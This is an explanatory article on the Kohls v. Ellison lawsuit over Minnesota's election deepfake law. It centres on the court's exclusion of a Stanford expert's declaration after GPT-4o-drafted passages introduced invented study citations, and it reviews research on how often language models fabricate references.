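# Kohls v. Ellison: the exclusion of Jeff Hancock's expert declaration over AI-fabricated citations

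## What was the lawsuit about, and why did Minnesota call an expert?

*Kohls v. Ellison* is a federal lawsuit over a Minnesota law that makes it a crime to spread certain deepfakes before an election. Deepfakes are images, recordings and videos made with artificial intelligence (AI) in which real or invented people appear to say or do things that never happened. A political satirist and a state legislator sued in September 2024, arguing that the law violates the First Amendment's protection of free speech. The case drew attention outside Minnesota because of a sworn declaration the state filed on November 1, 2024 by Jeff Hancock, a Stanford professor who studies deception and technology. Two of the studies he cited did not exist, and he had drafted parts of the declaration with GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model. Judge Laura Provinzino excluded the declaration on January 10, 2025.

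### What the law prohibits

Minnesota's legislature passed the law, section 609.771 of the state's statutes, in 2023, in a bill that also banned AI-generated revenge pornography. The section punishes sharing a deepfake or agreeing to share one, but not making one. Under the original text, the Minnesota Legislature's *Use of Deep Fake Technology to Influence an Election* (2023), a prosecutor had to show that the person sharing the deepfake knew or reasonably should have known it was fake, and meant to injure a candidate or influence an election's result. The deepfake also had to be shared without the depicted person's consent and within 90 days before an election.

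Much of the later argument was about the definition of a deepfake. The item must be "so realistic that a reasonable person would believe" it shows something the depicted person really said or did, and its production must have depended substantially on technical means rather than on a person's skill at impersonation. The second condition protects comedians who do voices. According to the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Plaintiffs’ Reply Memorandum of Law* (2024), a brief by one of the two legal groups behind the lawsuit, a legislator worried during the debate that the bill might outlaw *Saturday Night Live*. A state senator replied that the show's fans could "rest easy", and the brief explains that its performers impersonate politicians in person.

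The legislature amended the law in 2024, with effect from July 1. In the current text, the Minnesota Legislature's *Use of Deep Fake Technology to Influence Election*, it is no longer enough that someone should have known the item was fake: the person must have known, or have acted with reckless disregard. The time limits changed too. The ban now covers the 90 days before a party's nominating convention, and also the period after absentee voting starts ahead of a primary or general election. (In January 2025 the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Denying Plaintiffs’ Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2025) described these periods as additions to the old window of 90 days before an election. The amended text no longer contains that window.)

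An ordinary violation carries up to 90 days in jail and a $1,000 fine. The maximum rises to 364 days and $3,000 if the offender intended to cause violence or bodily harm, and to five years and $10,000 for a repeat offense within five years. Since 2024, a convicted candidate for state or local office also forfeits the nomination or office and can be barred from other offices. Separately, the attorney general, a county or city attorney, the depicted person or an injured candidate can ask a court to stop someone who seems about to share a deepfake.

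### The people on each side

Christopher Kohls makes conservative political videos under the name "Mr Reagan". The Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Plaintiffs Christopher Kohls & Mary Franson’s Verified Complaint* (2024) puts his audience at roughly 370,000 subscribers on YouTube and 120,000 followers on X. On July 26, 2024, he posted a mock campaign advertisement for Kamala Harris, then vice president and the presumptive Democratic presidential nominee. The video, which is just under two minutes long, combines real clips of Harris with an AI imitation of her voice reading a script by Kohls. The imitation calls her "the ultimate diversity hire" and says Joe Biden taught her to hide her incompetence. Kohls put the word "parody" in the title and added a notice that sound or visuals had been altered.

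Elon Musk, the owner of X, posted the video there with the comment "This is amazing", and according to the complaint, his post drew over 100 million views. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, responded that manipulating a voice this way should be illegal, and in September he signed two bills on election deepfakes. Kohls sued California over both. He came across Minnesota's law while looking further into such laws.

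His co-plaintiff, Mary Franson, is a Republican member of the Minnesota House of Representatives who regularly shares AI-generated political jokes. She had retweeted Musk's post to about 14,700 followers without a parody label. A conviction could have led to a fine and the loss of her seat. She opposed the 2024 amendments but had voted for the original law in 2023, and that vote later counted against her.

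They sued two officials. Keith Ellison, Minnesota's attorney general, defends the state's statutes in court and can seek injunctions under this one. Chad Larson is the county attorney of Douglas County, where Franson lives, and would bring any criminal charges there. Larson told the court he was not investigating anyone under the law. Ellison's office supplied the expert evidence.

### Why the state needed facts so early

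On October 11, 2024, two weeks after filing the suit, Kohls and Franson asked for a preliminary injunction, a court order that blocks a law or an act while the lawsuit is undecided. A federal court grants one only if the side asking for it clearly shows that it will probably win the case, that it will probably suffer irreparable harm in the meantime, that the balance of hardship favors it, and that the order would serve the public interest. Most of the argument that autumn concerned who would probably win, though Provinzino eventually denied the motion on the question of harm.

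Ellison first argued that the law does not cover parody. He said a parody is something no reasonable person would take for fact, so it cannot meet the definition of a deepfake. The plaintiffs answered that the statute contains no exception for parody and that a cloned voice is realistic whether or not the script is a joke. Some people had treated the Harris video as deceptive. Fact-checkers issued alerts about it, and Senator Amy Klobuchar said it violated X's policy on misleading media. The plaintiffs also cited paragraph 8 of Hancock's declaration, where he wrote that viewers are less likely to question a deepfake that fits what they already expect. The Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute argued that critics had said the same about this video.

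If the law did cover such videos, the state had to justify it. American courts usually apply strict scrutiny to laws that restrict political speech because of its content, which means the government must show that the law serves a compelling interest and that no less restrictive measure would work. The plaintiffs relied on *281 Care Committee v. Arneson*, a 2014 decision by the regional federal appeals court against an earlier Minnesota law on false campaign statements. Ellison argued that the case was different because the earlier law had targeted falsity itself rather than the harm that falsehoods cause.

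The less restrictive measure at issue was counterspeech, which means answering false speech with more speech instead of banning it. If Harris's campaign can reply within the hour that the voice is fake, the case for jailing the person who shared it is much weaker. In *281 Care Committee*, the appeals court had treated counterspeech as the normal remedy for a campaign falsehood and had required the state to show why it would not work. So Ellison had to persuade the court that deepfakes differ from ordinary campaign lies. Techdirt's *Professor Apologizes For Using Fake AI-Generated Citations* describes the hiring of Hancock as likely part of an effort to establish the compelling interest that strict scrutiny requires.

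In passages that his opponents quoted, Ellison's office argued that once a deepfake spreads, it is unlikely that everyone whose decisions it affects will see the reply, and a reply cannot correct people it does not reach. The plaintiffs responded in the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Plaintiffs’ Reply Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion to Exclude* (2024) that this "is true of all speech". They argued that no correction reaches everyone who heard the original lie, and that if this were enough to justify a ban, several leading free-speech cases could have come out the other way. This is a good answer to the general argument, and to meet it the state needed evidence that people believe deepfakes more readily than other falsehoods, or go on believing them after a warning.

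Timing was the other weak point. The plaintiffs conceded that counterspeech might be impossible on the eve of an election, but thought it obviously possible 90 days before. They noted that paragraph 19 of Hancock's declaration discussed deepfakes released "right before the election (days or even hours, rather than weeks)". His strongest scenario therefore covered a much shorter period than the law did.

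How well counterspeech works against deepfakes is a factual question, so a court can hear evidence on it. Provinzino later treated it as a fact that bears on the legal question but is separate from it. The state's response was due on November 1, when the case was barely a month old and the parties had not begun discovery, the stage at which each side can demand documents and question the other's witnesses. The practical way to give the judge facts was therefore through written statements from experts.

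### The two experts and the rules for them

An expert declaration is a written statement in which a specialist gives facts and opinions to the court, in place of testimony from the witness stand. The specialist signs it under penalty of perjury, which means that knowingly false statements can be punished as a crime. Courts give weight to this affirmation because at this stage they often can't watch a witness answer questions. Judge Provinzino of the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, in the *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Plaintiffs’ Motion to Exclude*, quoted earlier rulings that the affirmation is meant to make signers aware of how serious the act is, and so more truthful.

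Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence requires expert testimony to be reliable, and in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993) the Supreme Court held that a trial judge must make sure it is before admitting it. A judge can exclude testimony even from a well-qualified expert, for instance if it offers a conclusion with no method behind it. Lawyers ask the judge to exclude the other side's expert testimony by filing a *Daubert* motion. Ellison and the plaintiffs disagreed about whether this reliability test applies in full at the preliminary-injunction stage.

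Ellison submitted two declarations. One came from Jevin West, a professor at the University of Washington who directs its Center for an Informed Public, which studies misinformation. West explained how deepfakes work, how cheap they have become to make and how fast they spread on social media. His examples included a robocall in Joe Biden's voice that urged New Hampshire Democrats not to vote in the 2024 primary, and a fake recording of a candidate boasting that he had rigged a Slovak election, released days before the vote. Ellison's office cited West's declaration in December when it argued that replies to a deepfake do not reach everyone the deepfake reaches.

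Hancock wrote the other declaration. He is a professor of communication at Stanford and the founding director of the Stanford Social Media Lab, and much of his research examines how trust changes when software helps people write to each other. His lab found that the short replies an email program suggests influence how people write even when they do not use them. He was an obvious choice for the state, and the plaintiffs at first accepted that both men were well published in their fields.

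The Stanford Daily's *Stanford misinformation expert accused of using AI to fabricate court statement* (2024) reported that Hancock's declaration was 12 pages long, with 15 citations, and that he earned the government rate of $600 an hour for it. He affirmed under penalty of perjury that everything in it was "true and correct". He argued broadly that deepfakes make misinformation more persuasive and resist ordinary fact-checking.

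Two of Hancock's more specific claims each relied on a study that does not exist. The first was that people are more likely to believe deepfake videos than written misinformation because the videos "engage multiple senses simultaneously", as quoted in the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Plaintiffs’ Response Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Keith Ellison’s Motion* (2024). The second was that deepfakes are hard to disbelieve because the technology makes possible "seamless and lifelike reproductions". The Volokh Conspiracy's *Apparent AI Hallucinations in AI Misinformation Expert's Court Filing Supporting Anti-AI-Misinformation Law* reproduces that claim from paragraph 21 of his declaration, where he added that people who have been told about deepfakes may still fail to tell real footage from fake.

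Both claims mattered to the state's case. If video persuades where text does not, the old precedents on false campaign literature fit deepfakes badly. If a warning does not help people spot a fake, counterspeech can fail even with the people it reaches, which goes further than West's point about reach. The state needed research most for these two claims, but a judge who looked up the references would not have found the cited papers.

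Lawyers and computer scientists call such references hallucinated citations. The law firm Dechert (2024), in a note on the case, defined AI hallucinations as artificially created data that look legitimate but do not exist. A language model writes by predicting likely text, and academic references follow a rigid pattern of authors, year, title and journal. The model can therefore produce a convincing reference to an article that does not exist, and a reader can detect this only by looking for the article.

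Hancock knew that AI systems could make things up. In February 2023, less than three months after ChatGPT's release, he told Stanford News (2023) that the best systems of the day gave accurate information 50% or 70% of the time and were not ready to use straight off the shelf. "They can also produce falsehoods or make stuff up," he said, calling this "hallucinating." The plaintiffs quoted his warning about made-up answers in their brief of December 4, 2024. Hancock had said in 2023 that the accuracy figures would probably change with GPT-4, which was about to appear, but he did not qualify the warning in this way. He used GPT-4o, a still later model, for the declaration, so the 2023 figures are a poor guide to its accuracy.

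## How did nonexistent studies get into a sworn declaration, and how were they found?

Two weeks after Ellison filed the Hancock declaration, the plaintiffs' lawyers told the court that it cited a study that does not exist. They moved to exclude the state's expert evidence on November 15, 2024, and Dechert dates their supporting memorandum to the next day. In most of the memorandum, they argued that both experts' opinions were conclusory and inconsistent with their earlier writings, but their first argument concerned a single reference in paragraph 21 of Hancock's declaration, "Hwang et al., 2023".

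### Checking the Hwang study

In paragraph 21 of his declaration, Hancock claimed that deepfakes are hard to disbelieve, even for people who know that deepfakes exist. His reference list attributed the supporting study, "The Influence of Deepfake Videos on Political Attitudes and Behavior", to J. Hwang, X. Zhang and Y. Wang, and listed it as pages 165 to 182 of an issue of the *Journal of Information Technology & Politics*. The entry ended with a DOI (digital object identifier), a code that publishers assign to an article so that links to it keep working.

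Eugene Volokh, a law professor, reproduced the lawyers' account of their search on his blog, The Volokh Conspiracy. The lawyers followed the DOI and reached an error page that read "DOI NOT FOUND". The journal is real, so they checked the cited pages, which held two entirely different articles, according to the Minnesota Reformer's *Misinformation expert cites non-existent sources in Minnesota deep fake case* (2024). They searched Google and Bing for the title and fragments of it but found no match. On Google Scholar, they found no article by an author called Hwang that fit the description and contained the word "deepfake".

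Together, these results left little doubt that the cited article did not exist. Any one of them could have an innocent explanation, since authors mistype DOIs and page numbers, and search engines miss articles. But a mistyped DOI or page number would not keep an article's title from appearing in three search engines.

Nothing in the entry looked wrong. The journal publishes on this subject, the title sounds plausible for a paper written by 2023, and hardly anyone can tell whether a DOI is real by looking at it. In *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, an audit of invented academic references, Naser (2026) notes that these references often attach real researchers' names to titles that nobody published.

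The plaintiffs' lawyers suspected ChatGPT but told the court they did not know how the reference had got into the declaration. Their lead attorney, Frank Bednarz, wrote that Hancock "(or his assistants) didn't even bother to click" on it, according to The Stanford Daily. Neither Hancock nor Ellison's office answered the Reformer's questions.

### Volokh finds a second one

Volokh also checked the sources the lawyers had not flagged, and on November 19 he reported that he could not find the one cited in paragraph 19 either. The reference list gave it as "Deepfakes and the Illusion of Authenticity: Cognitive Processes Behind Misinformation Acceptance", a 2023 article by J. De keersmaecker and A. Roets in *Computers in Human Behavior*, another real journal. The Stanford Daily later tried the DOIs and searched the journals' archives for both articles and found neither.

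The details of the second reference are consistent with each other. Its DOI contains the journal's initials and ends in the article number given elsewhere in the entry. Its title also resembles the sentence that cites it, in which Hancock wrote that deepfake videos create "a stronger illusion of authenticity" than text does. A reader who compared the two would have thought the study seemed to support the claim.

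Volokh assumed the mistake was innocent and emailed Hancock, who promised a statement within days. In The Volokh Conspiracy's *Androids Dreaming of Electric Sheep* (2024), Volokh wrote that when a colleague, John Villasenor, typed the reference into Google, the AI Overview, a machine-written summary above the search results, presented the fake article as real. The summary did so consistently on Saturday, November 23, but had stopped appearing for Volokh by Monday morning. He suspected that his own post was partly to blame, since it had quoted the full reference as an example of a fake. Anyone who searched for the article that weekend and read only the summary could have concluded that it existed.

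### Hancock's account

Ellison's office contacted Hancock after reading the motion. On November 27, Ellison filed a second sworn declaration from Hancock, explaining the errors. In its opening paragraph, reproduced in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Acknowledgment of AI Hallucinations in AI Misinformation Expert's Declaration* (2024), Hancock acknowledged three citation errors. He added that he had written and reviewed the substance of the original declaration himself and stood behind every claim in it.

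Hancock described his work as having search, analysis and drafting phases. He surveyed the research on deepfakes with Google Scholar and GPT-4o. According to the plaintiffs, who quoted parts of this account, he also had the model summarize articles and used it to "refresh for the most recent scholarship". To draft the declaration, he outlined its sections in Microsoft Word and listed the main points of each. He ended two of these lists with "[cite]" to remind himself to add the reference later. Techdirt notes that such markers are common in legal drafts.

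Hancock sometimes pasted his bullet points into GPT-4o for help with drafting. He wrote that he could not remember the exact prompts behind paragraphs 19 and 21, but he gave his best reconstruction, which Techdirt quotes at length. Both prompts begin with an instruction to "draft a short paragraph based on the following points" and end with "[cite]". For paragraph 19, the points were that people are more likely to believe deepfake videos, that the videos draw on multiple senses, and that showing public figures doing or saying things they never did exploits a bias toward believing video. For paragraph 21, he listed the realism of the new technology, a "recent study" in which people struggled to tell real from fake even after learning of the deepfake, and the special problem of social media.

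GPT-4o returned finished paragraphs, each with an invented reference in place of the reminder. Hancock said the model "must have interpreted my note to myself as a command". A simpler explanation might be that nothing in the prompt separated the note from the instructions. A language model receives pasted text as one continuous input, and at that point in a paragraph of academic prose, the likely next text is a name and a year in parentheses.

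Hancock then pasted the paragraphs back into Word and, by his account, edited the declaration extensively. Techdirt explains that he would normally have searched the document for "[cite]" to find missing references, but the model had deleted those markers from these two paragraphs. Hancock wrote that without them he overlooked the fake references and forgot to add the real ones. He said he knew both articles he had meant to cite and had co-written one of them. Ellison asked the court to accept a version of the declaration that cited both.

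The filed text fits Hancock's account, but this is only modest support for it. The three sentences of paragraph 21 cover the technology, the study and social media, in the same order as the reconstructed prompt. The Hwang reference comes at the end of the third sentence, where "[cite]" would have been, although the second sentence is the one that mentions a study. Hancock reconstructed the prompts after the problem had come to light, when he could consult the finished paragraphs, so they would probably match even if his memory was inaccurate.

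Naser's audit, a more independent test, put questions on the same topics to ten language models, sometimes asking for references and sometimes not. Among 3,030 answers to questions that did not ask for references, Naser found no formal citations. That suggests models cite when something in the prompt calls for it, as "[cite]" plausibly did. But the audit tested GPT-4o-mini, a smaller version of the model Hancock used. For these answers, Naser also counted a citation only if it had at least two of three features: an author and year, a journal or conference name, and a DOI or volume and page numbers, so "(Hwang et al., 2023)" alone would not have counted.

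### The third error and the software he did not use

The placeholder explains two of the three errors. In the third, the declaration cited a real article but listed four incorrect author names. Government Technology's *Judge Blasts Stanford AI Expert's Credibility Over Fake, AI-Created Sources* reports that Hancock attributed these to the chatbot as well. This mistake seems to have come from a different step. Hancock also used GPT-4o and Google Scholar to create the declaration's list of citations, according to The Stanford Daily's *Stanford misinformation expert admits to ChatGPT 'hallucinations' in court statement* (2024).

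Hancock had a second chance to catch the fakes in the reference list. Each was mentioned briefly in the text and then listed in full with a title, a journal and a DOI, and clicking either DOI would have exposed the problem.

When Hancock writes academic articles, he typically validates his citations with reference software, which might have caught all three errors. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota noted, citing paragraph 14 of his own account, that he did not do this for the declaration. Such software usually builds a reference list from database records, and an article that was never published has no record to import.

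Hancock described asking ChatGPT to write paragraphs of his sworn statement, so some press accounts understated its role when they said he used it only to organize his citations. The Minnesota Reformer's *Misinformation expert used AI to draft testimony containing misinformation about AI* (2024) more accurately reported that he used GPT-4o to survey the literature and draft much of the declaration's substance. Even so, "much" may be too strong, since Hancock wrote that he "sometimes" pasted in his bullet points, and he maintained that the substance was his. His account and the Reformer's can both be true if "substance" means the points he listed and the model supplied some of the sentences.

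### What the plaintiffs did not believe

The plaintiffs accepted that GPT-4o had invented the references but doubted Hancock's description of his own part. In the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Plaintiffs' Response Memorandum of Law* (2024), filed on December 4, they called his claim of extensive editing "self-refuting". They argued that an expert who carefully reviews a text about his own field should notice articles he has never heard of.

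This counts strongly against any claim that he reviewed the declaration carefully. Only 15 references needed checking, and in paragraph 19 the unfamiliar names replaced a citation to an article that Hancock had co-written and had already cited two paragraphs earlier. It counts less against the claim that he edited a lot, because people can rewrite sentences for hours and skip over everything in parentheses, particularly if they believe they put it there themselves.

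The lawyers also objected to his research methods. Hancock had written that he was "already familiar with many of these articles", and they took "many" to mean that he had relied on GPT-4o's summaries of articles he had not read. His wording allows that reading but does not establish it. Their objection to his using the model to catch up on the latest research was stronger, because that research is the least likely to be in a model's training data. In Naser's audit, all ten models fabricated references more often when prompted for recent work than for foundational work.

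Their most practical complaint was that Hancock had reconstructed his prompts from memory, even though ChatGPT keeps a searchable history of past conversations. The Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute pointed out that those logs would contain his exact prompts. Anyone could also compare the model's answers with the filed declaration to see how much he had changed. The lawyers asked Ellison's office to tell him to preserve the logs. The office replied that it had passed the request to "Professor Hancock's counsel", so he had evidently hired his own lawyer by then.

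The plaintiffs had no way to demand Hancock's ChatGPT logs, because discovery had not begun. In the plaintiffs' reply of December 13, the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute reserved the right to investigate his use of ChatGPT if Ellison later tried to qualify the testimony. Provinzino's order of January 10 relies on Hancock's explanatory declaration for how the errors arose and does not mention any logs. She found the explanation plausible, and it is, but nobody has checked it against the logs.

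Hancock said that the model inserted references in only two places, but the public record does not show how many other paragraphs it drafted, or whether the prompts for those paragraphs also contained "[cite]". It is also unclear whether Ellison's office knew that he was using AI. The office told the court that it had not known about the fake citations, but this does not rule out that it knew about the AI use, and even the plaintiffs called the record inconclusive. The Minnesota Reformer asked Hancock whether the office had known beforehand, and whether he had used AI in any of the dozen or more other cases where he had been an expert witness. He did not respond, and the office would not comment beyond its filings.

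### How often models invent citations

The problem did not disappear with later models. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) tested eight ChatGPT models at Princeton University, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.1, each of which had been the default for free users. The researchers collected real court filings that contained AI-invented citations, worked out what prompts could have produced them, and gave the same 92 prompts to every model. They checked the more than 8,000 case citations in the answers against two legal databases, CourtListener and Westlaw. They counted a citation as hallucinated if the case did not exist or if the name belonged to one case and the volume and page reference to another.

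The GPT-3.5 models invented around 25% of their citations. The lowest rate, 1.23%, came from the mid-2024 release of GPT-4o, the model Hancock used a few months later. The rate then rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1 in late 2025, a difference unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.001). All these figures are lower bounds, because the test did not count real cases cited for points they do not support. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson give a shorter account of the work in *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, where they conclude only that the rates for free and low-cost models are probably not improving in legal work.

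The newer models also cited more cases per document, and less famous ones, so anyone checking a document had more to look up. Liu and colleagues counted over 1,000 court filings with fabricated citations, and the number was still growing.

The Princeton researchers' 1.23% figure comes from testing citations to American court cases. Hancock needed psychology and communication research, and models do considerably worse with academic references, so the figure is not the chance that GPT-4o would invent a study for him. In *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication*, Linardon and colleagues had GPT-4o write short literature reviews on three mental disorders in June 2025. According to Naser's summary, it made up 6% of the references on major depression, but 28% to 29% on less familiar conditions such as body dysmorphic disorder.

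Naser's own tests covered engineering, climate science, biomedicine and AI research. Fabrication rates ranged from 11.4% for GPT-5-mini to 56.8% for Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, with GPT-4o-mini at 45.3%. These rates are somewhat too high because they count every reference with no match in three scholarly databases as fabricated. Naser had another model search the web for 75 such references, and 8 turned out to be real. Even so, the rates are far above the Princeton figures. Research on deepfakes was still a young field in 2024, so Hancock's topic may have been closer to body dysmorphic disorder than to depression.

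## Why did the judge exclude the declaration and refuse a corrected one?

On November 27, 2024, after learning that two sources in the Hancock declaration did not exist, Ellison asked Provinzino for permission to replace it with a corrected version that cited real articles instead of the invented ones. The Volokh Conspiracy reported that Hancock attached a copy with the changes marked and a marked-up reference list. The deadline had been November 1, so the new version was 26 days late.

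### The request for a late correction

A federal court may accept a late filing if a party missed the deadline because of "excusable neglect". Ellison argued that his office had not known about the invented citations and had relied on Hancock to find the literature. He also argued that the "substance of the declaration will not change", and that the office had acted as fast as it could once it knew. The Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute quoted and answered these arguments in its December 4 opposition.

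In *Sugarbaker v. SSM Health Care* (1999), the regional federal appeals court named four factors as particularly important:

- whether accepting the late filing could prejudice the other side, meaning harm it unfairly
- how long the delay was, and how it might affect the case
- why the party was late, and whether it could reasonably have avoided this
- whether the party acted in good faith

The plaintiffs argued that all four counted against Ellison.

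On prejudice, the plaintiffs denied that the substance was unchanged, because the whole purpose of the new version was to supply real sources for claims that had none. Ellison had cited cases in which courts accepted replacement declarations, but one of those replacements only swapped an electronic signature for a handwritten one, and another only changed the wording of the oath. The plaintiffs said that new sources would force them to rewrite their motion to exclude, and that without discovery they could not find out what else in the declaration came from ChatGPT.

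The plaintiffs counted as delay both the 26 days after the deadline and the 12 days Ellison took to respond to their motion. Volokh had confirmed the problem eight days before Ellison told the court. The plaintiffs had a weaker argument about how the delay affected the case. Ellison said the judge could hear his motion together with theirs, and she heard both in St. Paul on December 17, according to *Kohls v. Ellison* (2024), the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's web page on the lawsuit.

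The plaintiffs' best argument was that nothing outside Ellison's control had kept him from filing accurate references on November 1. Their lawyers and Volokh had both found the problem simply by checking the references. The lawyers cited a Texas bankruptcy court that had refused an almost identical replacement declaration because the party could have filed the added records on time. Ellison's only real answer was that his office had trusted an expert to know the research in his own field.

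The plaintiffs said Ellison could not claim good faith while he left on file a declaration that he admitted had "significant" errors. They predicted that he would keep relying on it even if Provinzino refused the corrected version. But in a later filing, which the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute quoted in its December 13 reply, he wrote that if she refused it, he "has no objection to the Court's exclusion of the original declaration". After this concession, the main dispute was whether Hancock could testify through a corrected declaration.

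### Does the new source support paragraph 19?

The plaintiffs also argued that one of the replacement sources did not support the sentence it was cited for. In paragraph 19, Hancock had written that people are more likely to believe deepfake videos than false text, because the videos engage several senses at once. He now cited *The Social Impact of Deepfakes*, a 2021 editorial that he and Jeremy Bailenson had written to introduce a journal's special issue on deepfakes. The editorial drew mostly on older research about deception and perception, because only a few studies had yet examined the social impact of deepfakes.

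The plaintiffs relied on a passage on the editorial's first page, where Hancock and Bailenson wrote that people detect deception about equally well in text, audio and video, at rates only slightly better than chance. The plaintiffs also quoted a line from the next page, that the impact of deception by deepfake "has the potential to be greater" than that of verbal deception, but dismissed it as speculation. On their reading, the research had found no difference between video and text.

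Hancock also relied on that next page in the part of his explanation that Techdirt published. The page describes evidence that vision dominates the other senses. In one type of experiment, participants give one response to a sound and another to a visual signal. They do this easily when the signals come separately, but often fail to respond to the sound when both come together. Hancock and Bailenson added that misleading images create more false perceptions than misleading words do, because people tend to trust material that resembles the real world, a tendency they called the "realism heuristic".

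The plaintiffs did not quote the sentence about the realism heuristic, which is in the same paragraph as the line they called speculation. That sentence comes close to the claim that people believe video more readily than text. The detection studies also support the plaintiffs less than they seem to, because most research on deception by video, as Hancock and Bailenson pointed out, has tested people telling lies in words, not fabricated footage.

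Even so, this is modest support for sworn testimony. The editorial's source for the realism heuristic is a 2008 book chapter, which predates deepfakes. The experiments also fit Hancock's explanation badly. He said deepfakes persuade because they engage several senses at once, but the experiments show one sense crowding out another.

The plaintiffs could also have used material from the editorial on counterspeech. Hancock and Bailenson wrote that people become less trusting when a third party warns them, and that they can develop resilience to deepfakes, much as they learned to distrust email spam. One article in the special issue found that a media literacy program in Korea helped people resist believing deepfakes. Its lead author's surname, Hwang, is also the first surname on the invented study in paragraph 21, where Hancock argued that knowing about deepfakes gives people little protection.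 This may be a coincidence.

### A looser test, which West passed

Judge Provinzino of the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota decided both motions on January 10, 2025. She first had to choose a standard for reviewing the expert evidence. The plaintiffs wanted a full *Daubert* analysis of whether each expert had used a reliable method. They argued that the Federal Rules of Evidence apply to all civil proceedings except for a short list that doesn't include preliminary injunctions.

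Provinzino declined. In *University of Texas v. Camenisch* (1981), the Supreme Court had said that judges usually decide these motions with less formal procedures and less complete evidence than at trial. Federal courts in the region had since relaxed the expert-testimony rules at this stage or set them aside. The plaintiffs had argued that *Camenisch* was about whether a dispute was moot, not evidence, but Provinzino did not address the objection.

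Judge Provinzino examined the "competence, personal knowledge and credibility" of each declaration and used the *Daubert* cases as "useful guideposts". She took the three criteria from a 2020 decision by a federal court in Iowa. That court had listed them as factors a judge may consider when deciding how much weight to give a sworn statement, but Provinzino used them to decide whether to consider the declarations at all.

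Provinzino allowed West's declaration. The plaintiffs had called it conclusory, though by December they objected only to its last paragraph and accepted the rest as background. Provinzino answered that even under *Daubert*, an expert may teach a court general principles without applying a method to the facts of the case. She said she would use West's declaration this way, including most of the last paragraph. She also rejected the argument that West had drawn a legal conclusion when he discussed the weaknesses of counterspeech, because he never testified that the state had met a legal standard.

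The plaintiffs' remaining argument was that West had contradicted his own 2020 book, and they quoted its claim that regulating misinformation violates the First Amendment. Provinzino pointed out that later in the same paragraph, West and his co-author wrote that a democracy needs citizens with access to reliable information, and that this argument "could justify governmental regulation of social media". She noted "some selective quotation" by the plaintiffs and added that an expert's opinion on a fast-changing technology could plausibly have evolved in four years.

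The plaintiffs had also called Hancock's declaration conclusory and inconsistent with his earlier writing. The judge did not exclude West's declaration over these arguments, so she probably would not have excluded Hancock's either if its citations had been real.

### Why Hancock's declaration failed

Provinzino accepted most of what Ellison and Hancock said about the errors. She called Hancock's explanation "helpful, thorough, and plausible", did not believe that he had cited fake sources on purpose, and commended him and Ellison for admitting the errors promptly. She also did not dispute his qualifications or adopt the plaintiffs' argument that the declaration was not the work of a qualified expert because "ChatGPT is not an expert". The plaintiffs had accepted in November that Hancock was well published, but made this argument after they learned how he had drafted the declaration.

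Provinzino excluded the declaration and refused a corrected one because Hancock had submitted fake citations under penalty of perjury. She wrote that even if the errors were innocent and the claims accurate, this "shatters his credibility with this Court". She did not accuse him of perjury, but she thought a judge should be able to trust a sworn declaration and that his carelessness had broken that trust. She found it "particularly troubling" that he had not used the reference software he uses for academic articles, since she would expect him to give a sworn document more attention than an article.

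She then listed the harms of fake sources, quoting a 2023 decision from New Mexico, *Morgan v. Community Against Violence*. Fake sources waste the opponent's time and money, waste the court's time and damage the legal system's reputation. In this case, the plaintiffs' lawyers had to search for an article that didn't exist and then oppose a motion to replace it.

Courts had already punished lawyers and litigants for citing cases that AI had made up, and Provinzino cited three examples. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a federal court in New York imposed sanctions. In *Park v. Kim*, a federal appeals court referred a lawyer for possible discipline. In *Kruse v. Karlan* (2024), a Missouri appeals court dismissed an appeal because of the fake cases in a litigant's brief. Provinzino concluded that the consequences "should be no different for an expert" who testifies under penalty of perjury.

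The comparison is a little unfair to Minnesota. In those three cases, the court acted against the people who had filed the fake citations. Here Hancock's reputation suffered, but the state lost the evidence, even though Provinzino accepted that its lawyers had not known about the fake citations. But Ellison's office had chosen Hancock and used his declaration in its brief, and it could have checked the 15 references before filing.

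### Should she have accepted the correction?

Hancock's side had a serious argument that the state should not lose an expert whose opinions may be sound over an honest mistake that takes two lines to fix. Only two of the references were invented, and a third had the wrong authors. Hancock said that he had real research for both of the affected claims and that, as Dechert quoted him, "correcting these errors does not in any way alter" his conclusions. Ellison pointed out that courts let experts revise their reports, and the plaintiffs conceded this for new or overlooked facts.

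Provinzino replied that the court "cannot accept false statements—innocent or not" in an expert's sworn declaration. This is a strong reason to exclude the original declaration. If Hancock overlooked two invented articles in a list of 15, a judge has no good reason to assume that he checked the other references or the text that GPT-4o helped him write. The oath exists partly so that judges don't have to check everything themselves.

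Her reply is weaker against the corrected declaration. By the time she ruled, the opposing lawyers and Volokh had all looked for errors in Hancock's references, so the revised list was probably among the best-checked pages in the case. But she had lost trust in Hancock himself, and she seems to have meant that new citations could not restore it. Excluding the corrected declaration makes sense for that reason.

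Instead of excluding the whole declaration, Provinzino could have followed the Iowa court's wording and given it less weight, or she could have struck only paragraphs 19 and 21. In *Concord v. Anthropic*, a federal court in California later struck only the affected paragraph of an expert's declaration. *How Unchecked AI Exposes Expert Opinions to Exclusion* (2025), a guide for lawyers and experts from the law firm Willkie, covers that case and concludes from such cases that the penalty grows with the error. Provinzino did not explain why a partial exclusion would have been too lenient for Hancock.

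Excluding only the two paragraphs would not have helped Minnesota much, however, because they contained the claims the state most needed. Provinzino described the rest of both experts' declarations as general background on AI, deepfakes and their dangers, and she already had that background from West's declaration.

The judge could also have made a practical argument for strictness. If experts could always substitute real sources after being caught citing fake ones, they would lose little by not checking their citations, and the other side would have to check them at its own expense. That justifies some penalty, though not necessarily excluding the whole declaration.

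### What the order left undecided

Provinzino refused to consider Hancock's testimony "in deciding Plaintiffs' preliminary-injunction motion" but did not bar him from testifying later in the case. Some summaries suggest a broader exclusion.

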